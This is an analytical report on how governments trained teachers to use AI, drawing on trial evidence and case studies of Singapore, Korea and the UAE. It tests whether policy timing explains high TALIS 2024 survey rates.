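A randomised trial can separate the effect of training from the enthusiasm of people who sign up for it. The OECD describes a trial that comes close to doing this, by Roy and colleagues (2024), with 259 teachers in 68 secondary schools in England. Teachers who received practical guidance on using generative AI averaged 56.2 minutes a week planning lessons and resources, compared with 81.5 minutes without it. This saved them about 25 minutes a week, or 31%, and the quality of their lesson plans and resources was no lower.

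This is decent evidence that guidance and a chatbot together save teachers time. It is weaker evidence for the guidance alone, since the chatbot might account for much of the time saved. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with teachers who had the same chatbot but no guidance. The results also concern planning time and the quality of materials, and don't show whether students learned more.

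The study that comes closest to linking support for teaching with students' results tested an AI tool rather than a training course. Wang and colleagues worked with 900 online tutors and 1,800 disadvantaged pupils in the United States. While teaching, some of the tutors received suggestions from Tutor CoPilot, an AI system that the researchers based on how good teachers give feedback. The share of pupils who mastered a topic rose by 4 percentage points overall, and by more among pupils whose tutors were inexperienced or had lower ratings. A classroom teacher with 30 students would have less time to read suggestions than these tutors did.

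Reviews of AI and teacher training can be misleading here because they often address using AI to train teachers rather than whether teachers should learn about AI. Lim's October 2026 review looked at this use of AI, including chatbots that act as coaches. Even on that question, Lim examined only 34 articles that directly addressed the topic, plus 59 that partly did, and called the common practices "tentatively effective".

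None of the studies described here tests whether training teachers in AI improves what their students learn. A trial to test this would need to assign whole schools at random, since teachers share what they learn in training with colleagues. Students would also need to take the tests without using AI. Otherwise the trial could count better chatbot-assisted work as learning, the mistake that the Turkish experiment exposed.

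Research on other kinds of teacher training gives some grounds for optimism. Kraft, Blazar and Hogan combined 60 studies designed to measure the causal effects of teacher coaching. They found that coaching improved teaching and student achievement, but less in large programmes than in trials with fewer than 100 teachers. The OECD suggests this is partly because it is hard to find enough good coaches. A ministry that wants to train tens of thousands of teachers in AI within a year or two faces the same difficulty, and few potential coaches have known the subject for long.

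## Singapore

In 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out, Singapore's government made education one of five national AI projects, alongside freight, municipal services, chronic disease and border control. Smart Nation's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which set out these projects, describes three pieces of software for schools. One would choose suitable activities for each student, another would mark short answers and essays, and a "learning companion" would motivate students and help them reflect on their work. All three would build on the Student Learning Space (SLS), an online platform the state launched in May 2018 for all teachers and students in the national school system.

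The government hoped to cut the time teachers spent on routine marking, but its plan for schools did not mention training teachers to use AI. Frontier Enterprise, a business technology publication, reported target dates of 2022 for marking English and 2025 for mathematics. The mathematics tool came out about two years early. The English tool was about a year late, and it gave feedback on basics such as spelling and grammar instead of marking whole essays.

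### The AI tools and when teachers got them

Singapore's teachers answered the OECD's survey between April and August 2024. The table shows which of the platform's main AI tools they could have known about by then.

| Tool | What it does | Release | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Learning System | Recommends what each student should study next | June 2023 | Before the survey |
| Mathematics Feedback Assistant | Gives hints, step-by-step feedback and suggested marks | June 2023 | Before the survey |
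| Short Answer Feedback Assistant | Drafts marks and comments on short answers | December 2023 | Before the survey |
| English Feedback Assistant | Comments on spelling, grammar and sentence structure | December 2023 | Before the survey |
| Authoring Copilot | Drafts lesson activities and quizzes | June 2024 | During the survey |
| Data Assistant | Finds patterns in a class's written answers | November 2024 | After the survey |

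Students answer questions on a topic, and the Adaptive Learning System uses machine learning to estimate what they have mastered and recommend further activities. Teachers can follow each student's progress and help those who are stuck. According to the Bangkok Post, the ministry extended AI for mathematics to public primary schools nationwide in 2023, after a two-year pilot in 33 schools.

Singapore's Ministry of Education said in *More Support for Schools and Students to Shape the Future of Learning* (2023) that the system had started with three mathematics topics for Primary 5, when pupils are about 11. By July 2024 it covered upper primary mathematics and upper secondary geography, according to The Straits Times' *MOE’s newest AI tools and how schools are using them* (2024). It therefore had little to offer lower secondary teachers, the group measured by Singapore's 76% training rate,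 unless they also taught older students.

The Short Answer Feedback Assistant is more relevant to the survey because it works for any subject and level. A teacher enters a question and a mark scheme. The tool compares each student's answer with the scheme and drafts a mark and a comment, which the teacher can edit. On 19 June 2024, Singapore's Ministry of Education added the option of marking against a rubric, a grid of criteria, when there is no mark scheme, according to its *What's new in R1* (2024).

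The Data Assistant came too late to affect the survey. The Ministry of Education scheduled its release for 29 November 2024 (*What's new in R2*, 2024). Teachers can use it to ask questions about a whole class's written answers or discussion posts. It summarises the main themes, identifies common misconceptions and groups students by criteria, so a teacher can send the same comment to everyone who made the same mistake.

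Singapore's education ministry built its own AI tools rather than buying commercial products. In ITU's *AIEd Initiatives in Singapore Student Learning Space* (2024), an entry for a United Nations technology prize, the ministry argued that this made the tools easier to explain and control. It also noted that teachers can share lessons that use the tools through a gallery on the platform.

### How Singapore trains its teachers

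The state employs public school teachers and starts paying them before they qualify. An older account from the publisher Tudor Rose describes trainees as public servants on a "generous stipend". They train at the National Institute of Education (NIE), part of Nanyang Technological University. The institute also runs courses for serving teachers, and was training about 18,000 of them a year at the time of that account.

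Teachers in Singapore are entitled to 100 hours of professional development a year, according to *Teachers, Teacher Education, and Professional Development*, part of the PIRLS 2016 international reading study. FutureLearn, an online course provider, dates the entitlement to the late 1990s. It also says that many schools set aside an hour a week for professional learning, and that teachers can apply for ten weeks of leave on full pay after 12 years. The entitlement does not show how many hours teachers use or how many concern AI, but it does give the ministry existing time for training teachers to use new tools.

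The ministry set up the Academy of Singapore Teachers to coordinate this training. The academy runs workshops, mentoring and conferences, many of them led by "master teachers", experienced teachers whose job is to develop their colleagues. In March 2020 the ministry also launched SkillsFuture for Educators, a guide to help teachers plan their own training. Its six areas were among the top learning needs teachers reported in a 2019 survey by the academy, according to Schoolbag's *Moving forward with SkillsFuture for Educators*. The guide is also meant to develop teachers' digital skills, according to Education Profiles, a UNESCO database of national policies.

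In February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Singapore's Ministry of Education (2023) advised that students could use it to explain concepts, write practice questions and find errors in their work, but not as a substitute for a teacher. Mothership (2023), a Singaporean news site, reported that Chan Chun Sing, then education minister, promised teachers guidance and resources and said groups of educators were already discussing how to use the technology. Anything teachers learned that February was too early to count in the survey, but a group still meeting a few months later could count.

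By May 2024 the NIE offered several courses on AI, including an introduction and one on generative AI in Singapore's schools, according to SingTeach (2024), the institute's magazine. Some were for serving teachers and others for trainees or graduate students. Trainees also had to take a technology course that covered AI, but TALIS does not count initial training.

The one enrolment figure reported at the time came from The Straits Times, which said that over 100 master's students had signed up for the institute's courses on AI and data analytics. Even if all of them were serving teachers, they would be about 0.3% of the 29,605 teachers in Singapore's primary schools, secondary schools and junior colleges (which prepare students for university). Most of the learning behind the 76% figure must therefore have come from elsewhere, and much of it was probably short and informal.

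### From a ministry decision to a classroom

The Short Answer Feedback Assistant is a good example of how a decision in the ministry reaches a teacher.

1. On 20 September 2023, Chan announced the tool at the ministry's annual planning seminar, which brings together more than 1,600 school leaders and educators. It was part of a new EdTech Masterplan 2030, which schools would carry out in stages from 2024.
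2. In December 2023 the ministry added the tool to SLS. Schools already used the platform, so they did not have to choose or buy a product.
3. On 20 February 2024 the ministry's Educational Technology Division emailed schools a description of the tool, a user guide and an address for questions, which Singapore's Ministry of Education's *ETD Resources* (2024) reproduces.
4. The division trained teachers to use each tool and fix common problems. Under the masterplan, the ministry also offered advice to subject departments through school clusters, the groups into which it organises schools.
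5. Within schools, heads of department could encourage teachers to plan lessons together and help colleagues with the technology, as the guide *Technology-transformed learning, to prepare students for a technology-transformed world* recommends.
6. Teachers then adapted the tool to their own subjects. At Pasir Ris Crest Secondary School, for example, the head of biology, Lilian Teo, started setting written questions in quizzes that had previously relied on multiple choice.

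The first three steps took five months and ended before the survey began. Teachers could learn about AI this way, and truthfully say so in the survey, without taking a course.

Some of the training came from other teachers and went beyond the ministry's own tools. Tan, a physics teacher, gave a talk to colleagues on 16 July 2024, while the survey was still under way. *A.I. in the physics classroom* (Tan, 2024) covered ChatGPT, Gemini and other commercial products as well as the tools in SLS. Its examples included drafting lesson plans, mark schemes and worksheets.

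In March 2024, a month before the survey, an opposition politician called for more investment in professional development so that teachers could bring AI into lessons (Leader of the Opposition, *Artificial Intelligence in Education*, 2024).

### How the ministry explained the result

When the OECD published the results in October 2025, the Singapore Ministry of Education attributed teachers' readiness for new technology to its work on "platforms and skills". It also emphasised what teachers learn from one another. In Singapore, 87% of teachers said feedback from others had improved how they taught their subjects, compared with an OECD average of 71%. Among novice teachers, 42% had an assigned mentor, compared with 26% across the OECD. *Peer-sharing, training help teachers adapt* (2025), published in The Straits Times the next day, gave a similar explanation.

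This explanation fits the dates, since the ministry had released four AI tools, told schools about them and offered training before the first teacher answered the survey. But in its statement the ministry did not name a course or say how many teachers had taken one, so it is hard to tell how much of the 76% came from its efforts.

Some teachers seem not to have waited for the ministry. Samuel Tan, a specialist in the ministry's technology division, later said that some "ran ahead quite fast" and had been experimenting with AI since 2023 (Tushara, 2026, *All primary, secondary and JC teachers to complete compulsory AI modules*). If they taught themselves, that could also count as professional learning. The most likely explanation is that the state supplied tools and time for training, while keen teachers explored ChatGPT on their own and showed colleagues what they found.

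Singapore's teachers were also used to teaching with technology. The ministry reported that 81% worked in schools that had held online or hybrid lessons in the month before the survey, compared with 16% across the OECD. That experience, which grew out of the COVID-19 pandemic, probably made it easier to add AI to existing training.

### Compulsory modules from 2026

In July 2026 the education minister, Desmond Lee, told newly qualified teachers that the ministry had developed a Teacher AI Literacy Professional Learning Roadmap. He said it would start with the basics of AI and responsible use, then cover lesson design, assessment and teachers' own productivity (*Speech by Minister for Education Mr Desmond Lee at the Teachers' Investiture*, 2026). The broadcaster CNA gave marking scripts and grading projects as examples of how teachers could use AI in assessment (Ng, 2026, *MOE to provide teachers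 with more support on using AI*).

The ministry launched the roadmap in August 2026. Tushara reports that all teachers in primary schools, secondary schools and junior colleges must complete three online modules of about 30 to 45 minutes each. The first covers the fundamentals of AI, including ethics, safety and responsible use, and teachers must finish it by the end of 2026. The other two, due by the end of 2027, cover which uses of AI suit students of different ages, how AI affects students' thinking and how it can deepen their learning. More advanced courses for particular subjects will be available from 2027.

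Compulsory basic training can still reach teachers who have had none, even though Singapore's AI training rate of 76% is the highest in the world. That figure covers only lower secondary teachers, and about a quarter of them had no AI training in the previous year. The modules also apply to primary teachers, who will have to handle AI in class because the ministry introduces it to pupils from Primary 4, at about age 10.

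The ministry had other reasons besides coverage. Samuel Tan said teachers' early experiments showed that they needed clear guidance on which AI skills are useful for teaching. Candice Seet, a master teacher at the academy, said teachers differed in readiness and confidence. The 76% figure does not measure these differences.

The purpose of training had also changed. In 2024, the technology division taught staff how to operate each tool. The new modules deal more with how AI affects students, as many people worry that students use it to avoid thinking. Lee said the aim was to help teachers decide "when, how and whether" to use AI.

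The three modules take between 1.5 and 2.25 hours in total, or about 2% of the 100 hours of training that teachers are entitled to each year. This light load is probably one reason the ministry can make the course compulsory for nearly 30,000 people, but it leaves them little time to practise.

### Criticism and the ministry's replies

*Preparing educators for the AI-enhanced future*, by Looi, Yang and colleagues, argues that teachers urgently need AI literacy. It reports on an intensive 18-hour programme piloted with 19 mid-career teachers in Singapore over six weeks. The programme was at least eight times as long as the compulsory modules, but such a small pilot cannot establish how much training a whole workforce needs. The ministry describes the modules as only a starting point. According to Tushara, teachers can also learn from colleagues and academy workshops, and schools are free to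 plan further training.

Teachers' complaints in 2024 were more practical. Several told The Straits Times that having to check the tools' feedback reduced the time they saved. Tan, the physics teacher, said AI made errors when assessing students' answers. Wong Mei Ting, who teaches at Anderson Primary School, found the Authoring Copilot very useful and could plan a lesson in two or three days instead of about a week. But the tool could not read Chinese, so Wong had to translate instructions into English first.

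The ministry says it has invested in automated marking to reduce teachers' workload. Its survey results show that teachers spent six hours a week on marking in 2024, down from seven in 2018, while their total working week rose from 46 hours to 47. AI probably explains little of the fall in marking, since the short-answer and English tools had been available for at most eight months when teachers answered the survey.

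A larger worry is that teaching students with AI will make them dependent on it. Lee told parliament in February 2026 that the ministry was still studying how the tools affect learning. In May, Lee defended the ministry's approach by noting that national exams generally prohibit AI, so students who use it as a shortcut in their daily work will struggle to show that they have mastered a subject (Mothership, 2026). This gives students a reason to be careful, but if the exam comes at the end of a course, teachers may discover the problem late.

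In September 2026 Adeline Yong, a reader, wrote to The Straits Times that schools should also teach children when not to use AI. The ministry agreed, and replied in the newspaper's *Forum* (2026) that younger pupils still learn mainly from print and that teachers may withhold AI so that students have to work through a problem themselves.

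## Korea

More than 60% of Korea's lower secondary teachers said in 2024 that their professional learning had covered AI. The government was spending heavily at the time to prepare teachers for AI digital textbooks, but this may not fully explain the figure. Much of the training began shortly before the survey, during it or afterwards, and the textbooks did not reach schools until March 2025.

### How teachers trained before the textbooks

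Korea's trainee primary teachers generally come from the top of their school year, and applicants for public school teaching jobs must pass a hard exam, according to NCEE, an American education research organisation. After about three years of teaching, teachers usually take a longer course to upgrade their certificate.

The education ministry, regional education offices and universities provide training for serving teachers. The ministry and its public agency for educational technology, the Korea Education and Research Information Service (KERIS), together own and run many of the digital tools that schools use, according to the OECD's *Country Digital Education Ecosystems and Governance*.

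Teachers can also learn from one another through Knowledge Spring, an online network of 10,000 teachers. According to the OECD, they use it to ask colleagues across the country for advice and to choose courses and materials that suit their needs. TALIS counts both as professional learning.

According to the OECD, 12% of novice teachers in Korea had an assigned mentor, less than half the OECD average. Among recent graduates, 45% felt that their initial training had prepared them well to use digital tools, compared with 57% across the OECD. Many young teachers therefore had reason to seek training in technology after they started work.

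### The textbooks and the training plan

In February 2023 the ministry announced digital textbooks that would use AI to adjust the pace and difficulty of exercises for each student. Teachers would see data on how each student was doing. The ministry planned to start in March 2025 with English, mathematics and information (computing) in grades 3, 4, 7 and 10, then add other subjects by 2028.

The World Bank's *Teachers are leading an AI revolution in Korean classrooms* sets out the government's case for using AI in schools. Korean students compete intensely for university places, then enter a job market that demands new skills. If software handled routine tasks, teachers could spend more time on mentoring, projects and discussion. The government expected this to require teacher training, and the education minister, Lee Ju-ho, said that "success does not come from digital textbooks alone".

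*Transforming Education Now*, a March 2023 slide presentation from KERIS, listed teachers' professional development as one of the policy's five pillars (Seo, 2023). Lead teachers would learn first and then share their knowledge with colleagues. The ministry's first training targets were small, at 400 lead teachers in 2023 and 1,500 by 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily, a Korean newspaper.

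In April 2024 the ministry replaced this with a far larger plan, which The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Education Invests 381.8 Billion KRW in 'Digital Education Innovation'* describes. It set aside 381.8 billion won (about $280 million) for that year, and its main targets were:

- 34,000 lead teachers by 2026, with 11,500 trained in 2024, 11,500 in 2025 and 11,000 in 2026
- training visits to 3,000 schools in 2024 and 12,000 over three years
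- training for all teachers, starting in 2024 with 150,000 who taught in primary schools or taught mathematics, English or information.

The World Bank puts the budget for teacher training at about $0.74 billion over the three years.

### What came early enough to count

Korea followed the survey's southern schedule, which ran from July to October 2024, according to the OECD's *Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS) 2024 User Guide* (2026). Countries could adjust these dates. Singapore was on the same schedule, but its teachers answered between April and August. If Korea kept to the standard dates, training could count only if it took place between July 2023 and October 2024.

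| Training | When it took place | Could it count? |
|---|---|---|
| First 400 lead teachers | 2023 | Only from July 2023 |
| New lead-teacher courses | From 23 May 2024 | Yes, if teachers attended before answering |
| Visits to 3,000 schools | Planned for 2024 | Only visits before teachers answered |
| Courses for 600 instructors in Gyeonggi province | July 2024 | Yes, if instructors attended before answering |
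| Gyeonggi's textbook courses for other teachers | From September 2024 | Only for teachers who answered late |
| New university retraining programmes | From November 2024 | No |

The ministry's figures are targets, and they don't show how many teachers had finished a course by the time they answered the survey. Even if the ministry had met its full 2024 target of 11,500 lead teachers before the survey, the direct effect on the results would have been small. The ministry expected 34,000 lead teachers to provide two or three per school, so 11,500 would be about one per school at most. An average of 18 teachers answered the survey in each Korean lower secondary school, so one teacher per school would be less than 6% of respondents. Knowledge Spring's 10,000 members are also less than one per school.

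Lead teachers who started on 23 May 2024 had only a few months to pass on what they learned, and Korean schools have a summer break in that period. The school visits could have reached more people, but on 22 May the ministry was still taking applications from organisations to run them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Teacher Training Held Despite Incomplete Digital Textbook Development... Questions Raised About Effectiveness*.

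Training for ordinary teachers was later still in Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul. Its education office first trained instructors, then planned for them to teach English, mathematics and information teachers about the textbooks from September (The Asia Business Daily's *Gyeonggi Office of Education to Train 600 Expert Instructors*). It held one event for secondary English teachers on 28 September (The Asia Business Daily's *Q&A on English Education and the Use of AI Digital Textbooks*). By then, some of those teachers had probably already answered the survey.

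The lower secondary result is also too high for the priority courses alone to explain. If English, mathematics and information teachers made up a third of staff and all of them had learned about AI, 40% of the teachers of other subjects would also need to have done so for the overall rate to reach 60%. That is above the OECD average for all teachers, even though the ministry had not prioritized this group.

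The large training programme may have raised Korea's figure, but it can't explain most of it. General interest in ChatGPT, courses from regional offices and advice from colleagues probably explain more. The wider policy could also have raised the rate before that programme began. Some pilot schools used commercial AI teaching software in 2023 because the ministry had no prototype textbook yet, and staff who learned to use it after July 2023 could truthfully answer yes in the survey.

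### Why primary teachers were ahead

Korea was the only system where the OECD found primary teachers more likely than lower secondary teachers to have learned about AI. The textbook plan may explain this. Korean primary teachers usually teach most subjects to one class, so anyone who might have a grade 3 or 4 class in 2025 had reason to prepare. In lower secondary schools, the first textbooks covered only three subjects in grade 7, so teachers of other subjects, such as history, could wait.

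The ministry's priorities for 2024 followed the same pattern, covering primary teachers generally but only teachers of some subjects in secondary schools. If the programme had affected the survey results, one would expect roughly this difference between the two levels.

Primary teachers' higher rate of AI training is still weak evidence that preparation for the textbooks raised it. TALIS had not asked about AI before 2024, so primary teachers may already have been ahead when the ministry announced the textbooks. They may also have found general AI courses more useful because they prepare lessons in many subjects. A better test would compare teachers within lower secondary schools. If preparation for the textbooks raised the rate, English, mathematics and information teachers should have been more likely to report AI training than teachers of other subjects.

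Training also seems not to have led to much use. Only 43% of Korea's lower secondary teachers had used AI in the past year, so at least 17% had learned about it without using it. Training for a product that was not yet available could explain this, but so could a lack of equipment. Among teachers who had not used AI, 52% said their schools lacked the infrastructure for it, compared with an OECD average of 37%.

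A Korean study, *TALIS 2024 한국 초등교사의 AI 관련 전문성 개발 참여 경험과 교육적 활용* (2026), examines the survey answers of 3,123 primary teachers. Those who had learned about AI were more likely to have used it at all, but less likely to have used it for several specific tasks, including lesson planning and marking. The study suggests that courses focused too much on tools. Another possibility is that teachers who took up AI without training were enthusiasts who used it for many tasks, while courses brought in more cautious users.

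### The launch and the loss of textbook status

A teachers' union objected to the training before it started, saying in May 2024 that teaching people to use unfinished textbooks was "putting the cart before the horse". The ministry replied that the lead teachers would practise on a prototype with the core functions. One participant, a 28-year-old teacher named Son, worried that teachers might be unable to use what they had learned because schools' equipment varied so much between regions.

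The union had a point about timing. The ministry announced which textbooks it had certified on 29 November 2024 (Jung, 2024, *Korea to introduce AI textbooks in 2025 amid digital overuse concerns*) and then showed reporters the 76 approved titles (The Korea Herald, *AI textbook in classrooms*). If the survey closed in October as scheduled, no respondent had trained on a certified textbook before answering.

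Waiting for the finished product would have left about three months, including the winter holiday, to prepare teachers for the new school year. The ministry's launch date forced it to choose between training teachers on a prototype and barely training them, a choice that a later launch would have avoided.

Many parents had broader objections, especially to more screen time. Choi (2024) reported in *AI textbooks turmoil continues ahead of implementation in South Korea* that students' privacy and their reliance on devices were still controversial in August 2024. Lee defended the policy and promised teachers full support.

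Opponents in parliament then proposed a bill to let school principals decide whether to use the textbooks. Lee warned that it would cause "significant confusion" in schools that had been preparing for them, according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025). This was a fair concern, but schools had been preparing because the government had decided to move so quickly.

When the textbooks launched in March 2025, the ministry let schools choose whether to use them in the first year. In August 2025, after a change of government, the National Assembly reclassified them from official textbooks to supplementary materials. Schools could still use them, but teachers who had trained for a nationwide textbook could no longer expect every school to have it.

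### What survives when the product doesn't

Training for a particular product lets teachers practise with something specific, and a launch date gives them a reason to attend. Singapore's teachers could try their ministry's AI marking tool as soon as they heard about it. But Korea's new lead-teacher courses began almost ten months before the launch, so many participants would have had little chance to practise in their own lessons.

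How much of the training Korea wasted depends on what the courses covered. Teachers can use skills such as interpreting data on students' mistakes, or planning a lesson in which students work at different speeds, with almost any software, but knowing a particular textbook's menus is of little use if their school doesn't have it. The lead-teacher courses covered changes to teaching as well as the textbooks, so at least some of the money probably went toward skills that lasted.

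The ministry has kept the idea of lead teachers. In June 2026 it announced courses for 10,000 teachers who would specialise in using AI in lessons and lead change in their schools (Song, 2026, *교육부, AI 수업 이끌 교사 1만명 키운다*). The courses ran from 23 June to 7 August. The ministry had planned for a similar number of lead teachers, 11,000, in 2026 under the textbook programme, but the new courses are for "AI use" in general.

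Regional offices have continued to run their own training. The Sejong office, for example, offered courses on AI and digital teaching from September to November 2026. The headline *세종시교육청, AI를 배우는 교사에서, AI와 함께 수업을 설계하는 교사로* (Park, 2026) describes teachers moving from learning about AI to designing lessons with it.

Training for single products also continues. The Korean Federation of Teachers' Associations and the company Freewheelin plan free online sessions on 15 and 17 December 2026 about the company's AI teaching software, SchoolFlat (Baek, 2026, in *프리윌린·한국교총, AI 코스웨어 '스쿨플랫' 무료 온라인 교원 연수 개최*). Teachers lose little by attending such a session if their school later chooses different software. The textbook programme was riskier because the state had planned training for the whole workforce around one policy.

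Demand for trained teachers is likely to grow. The current government plans to increase the number of AI-focused schools from 730 to 2,000 by 2028 and make AI a core subject in the national curriculum, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea to foster AI talent across all stages of life*. But Moon (2025) reported in *South Korea eyes AI future, but classrooms struggle to prepare generation* that schools were already short of qualified computing teachers and that policymakers had not settled what AI education should include.

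Of 1,659 teachers surveyed by the Korea Institute for Curriculum and Evaluation, 62.9% said they used generative AI in lessons and assessment (Financial News' *6 out of 10 teachers use generative AI* (2026)). This figure covers all school levels and is not comparable with the 43% in TALIS, but it suggests that teachers did not need an official AI textbook to start using AI.

Korean teachers may need time more than another tool. Full-time lower secondary teachers in Korea spent six hours a week on administrative work in 2024, twice the OECD average. In *학생 200명 맡고 '맞춤 피드백' 하라니*, part of a September 2026 series produced with the teachers' federation, Song (2026) reported a proposal to give teachers more time to meet students and comment on their work before adding new classroom tools. The headline refers to teachers being expected to give personalised feedback while responsible for 200 students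 each.

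## The United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan

More than 60% of lower secondary teachers in both the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Kazakhstan said their professional learning had covered AI. According to the OECD, the survey ran from roughly March to May 2024 in the northern hemisphere, so only training between March 2023 and May 2024 could count. The UAE's state schools held a training week that covered generative AI in the middle of that period. Kazakhstan's largest AI course came more than a year after that period ended, which makes its high figure harder to explain.

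### The UAE's training weeks

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates. Its federal education ministry is responsible for state schools, while Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Sharjah have their own regulators for private schools.

AI has been a national priority in the United Arab Emirates since 2017, when the federal government launched its first AI strategy and appointed an AI minister. The current strategy runs to 2031, and Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, links it to an ambition to lead the world in AI-driven education. The strategy makes AI an obvious topic for teacher training, but it is not evidence that teachers received that training.

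The ministry did have a way to reach almost all of its teachers at once. In April 2018, about 1,500 trainers gave 25,000 teachers five days of sessions, according to the UAE Ministry of Education's *25,000 Teachers Complete the Specialized Training Program in the UAE* (2018). The content reflected the standards for the national teaching licence and varied by subject. For example, social studies teachers learned to use digital mapping systems, and computing teachers learned about programming and building robots. The ministry held similar training for 23,000 teachers at 297 sites in January 2020, according to its *Specialized Training Drives Excellence for Education Staff* (2020).

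The training week most relevant to the survey began on 11 December 2023. The Emirates Schools Establishment, the federal body then running state schools, organised 110 workshops for about 23,000 staff, including 18,000 teachers and 1,500 principals. The teachers' training covered generative AI and how to use it in teaching and learning, according to *انطلاق أسبوع التدريب التخصصي الثاني بمشاركة 23 ألف تربوي* (2023), a report in the Emirati Arabic newspaper Al Khaleej. This closely matches the wording of the TALIS question. Teachers answered the survey three to five months later, so the training was recent enough to count for all of them.

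Most state school teachers probably attended the December training week. Al Khaleej later reported that more than 23,000 people had taken part, and that the next training week, in March 2024, was only for kindergarten staff (*«أسبوع التدريب التخصصي» يصقل كفاءة المعلمين* (2024)). According to an announcement on the business news site Zawya, state schools had 23,492 education staff at the start of one school year, when 23,000 educators took part in the training week.

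It is less clear how many of the 18,000 teachers attended a session on AI, or how long those sessions lasted. The week included 110 workshops, so some teachers may have spent most of it on their own subject.

The December week was also limited to state schools, whereas TALIS covers private schools too. Suppose, for illustration, that state schools employ 40% of the UAE's lower secondary teachers. If all of them learned about AI that week, a third of private school teachers would also need to have learned about it for the national rate to reach 60%. If only half of the state school teachers did, two-thirds of private school teachers would need to have done so. The training week could therefore explain a large part of the UAE's result, but private schools must have contributed as well.

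The survey contains one weak sign that training in the UAE reached teachers at all levels. In four education systems, upper secondary teachers were significantly more likely than lower secondary teachers to have learned about AI. The OECD did not find this difference in the UAE, which also surveyed both levels. This would be expected if all teachers had attended the same training week, but there are other possible explanations. Comparing state and private schools would be a better test. If the December week raised the UAE's rate, lower secondary teachers in state schools should have been more likely than those in private schools to report having learned about AI.

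Teachers in the UAE are also used to structured support. According to the OECD, more than three-quarters of teachers new to their school had gone through a formal induction programme, and more than 30% of experienced teachers had an assigned mentor, compared with 5% across the OECD. Schools therefore already had several ways to introduce teachers to a new topic such as AI.

### The UAE's AI tutor

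The government's best-known AI project for schools in 2023 was a chatbot for students. In February 2023 the education minister, Ahmad Al Falasi, announced that the ministry was pursuing the idea of an AI tutor, in a speech that he said ChatGPT had written. This account comes from *A future-facing minister, a young inventor and a shared vision*, a promotional article by Microsoft, which supplied the underlying technology. *UAE working on ‘GPT-powered AI tutors’ to transform education* (Badam, 2023) reports that Al Falasi said in March that teachers would remain the mainstay of learning.

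The ministry chose ASI, a Dubai start-up whose founder, Quddus Pativada, was 20. ASI combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with a version of Falcon, a language model developed in the UAE, and matched the tutor to the national curriculum. The tutor worked in Arabic and English, and ASI designed it to answer a student's question with some information and a further question.

The partners were still preparing a pilot in November 2023 (Gulf Today, *Ministry of Education partners with ASI to launch AI-powered tutor for students*, 2023), and Khaleej Times reported that a limited launch was due that December. Microsoft's article describes a few teenagers trying a prototype and a small group of students about to test the school version.

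The tutor probably did little to raise the UAE's AI training rate directly. It supplemented lessons, unlike Korea's AI textbooks, and teachers whose students didn't have it could ignore it. But a minister praised ChatGPT within three months of its release, which made it fairly clear to teachers that they could try it and may have encouraged some to learn about AI on their own.

### Private schools and regulators in the UAE

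Private schools in Dubai were training teachers in AI before the emirate's government had a plan for it. Rizvi (2024) interviewed school leaders for *How UAE schools are training teachers to use AI to reduce workload* in June 2024, just after the survey. Gems Education, a school group, had a programme in which teachers showed one another how they used particular tools. Bloom World Academy had a group of teachers who acted as its AI leaders, and the school's training covered ethics, lesson planning and using AI platforms with pupils in class. Taaleem, another school group, had set up an AI task force earlier in 2024, though some of its schools had used AI for several years.

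Many private school teachers had said they worked up to 70 hours a week, especially before annual inspections, and school leaders hoped AI would cut the time spent on planning and administration.

Some of this training must have happened early enough to count, because school leaders described it as already under way. The interviews make a high rate in private schools believable, but they can't be used to estimate it, because they cover only a handful of schools in one emirate and include few dates and no attendance figures.

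Dubai's own plan came a few weeks too late. On 12 June 2024 the crown prince, Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, announced AI training for the emirate's teachers, to be organised with its school regulator, the Knowledge and Human Development Authority. It would combine practical and online sessions with regular assessments. The ten teachers with the most innovative uses of AI would share AED 1 million (about $270,000), according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches initiative to expand role of educators*. Joseph Nettikaden of Esol Education, another school operator, told Rizvi that the announcement would put pressure on private schools to improve. Dubai's government was adding to work that schools had already started.

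The link between policy and the survey result is fairly well documented for the UAE's state schools, where a large training week covered AI at a time when it could have affected the result. There is much less evidence for private schools.

### The UAE's AI curriculum and later training

In May 2025 the ministry announced that AI would become a subject in state schools, from kindergarten to grade 12, in the 2025–26 school year (Aletihad's *Ministry of Education introduces AI curriculum in public schools* (2025)). The youngest pupils would have one lesson every two weeks and the oldest one every week, within existing computing time. More than 1,000 teachers would teach the lessons after intensive training in the week before term, according to Khaleej Times (2025). Students would not sit exams in the subject (Gulf News' *UAE schools to introduce AI curriculum without exams*).

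Teachers answered the survey in the spring of 2024, too early for the curriculum or the training for it to have affected their answers. MENA Startup Digest's *UAE Teachers Emerge As Global Leaders In Classroom AI Adoption* wrongly cites the programme to train 1,000 teachers as an example of the national strategy behind the UAE's high rate of AI use.

The programme would have been too small to explain much in any case. A thousand teachers is less than 6% of the 18,000 the December 2023 training week was meant to reach. The programme also prepared them to teach AI as a subject, whereas the TALIS question was about using AI for teaching and learning. A history teacher who plans lessons with ChatGPT needs different training from a computing teacher who explains how it works.

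The ministry has continued its regular training weeks. Its week in December 2024 was for more than 24,000 educators and had over 66 workshops, totalling about 240 hours (UAE Ministry of Education's *Ministry of education launches specialised training week* (2024)). Arabian Business reported in 2025 that more than 23,000 teachers and leaders had completed 170 hours of training across 60 workshops. The 170 hours is almost certainly the combined length of all the workshops, or just under three hours per workshop, not the time each person spent in training. By August 2026, AI had become one of the stated aims of the training week, according to Dubai Eye 103.8's *UAE to train more than 24,000 educators ahead of new academic year*.

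Training specifically on AI has also grown. In October 2025 the federal government's AI office and Microsoft announced a "Teachers Track", part of a drive to train one million people in AI by 2027 (The National's *UAE teachers to be trained in use of AI to prepare pupils* (2025)). In May 2026 the UAE Ministry of Education opened another AI programme to all its teachers, in partnership with Hamdan Bin Mohammed Smart University.

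The largest of these programmes ran from 11 May to 30 June 2026. Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company Alef Education trained around 25,000 educators in 710 schools through an online platform. The ministry took part alongside the regulators for Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Sharjah, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE trains 25,000 teachers in AI in seven weeks* (2026). The regulators' involvement gave the programme direct access to private schools, which the state schools' training week in 2023 lacked.

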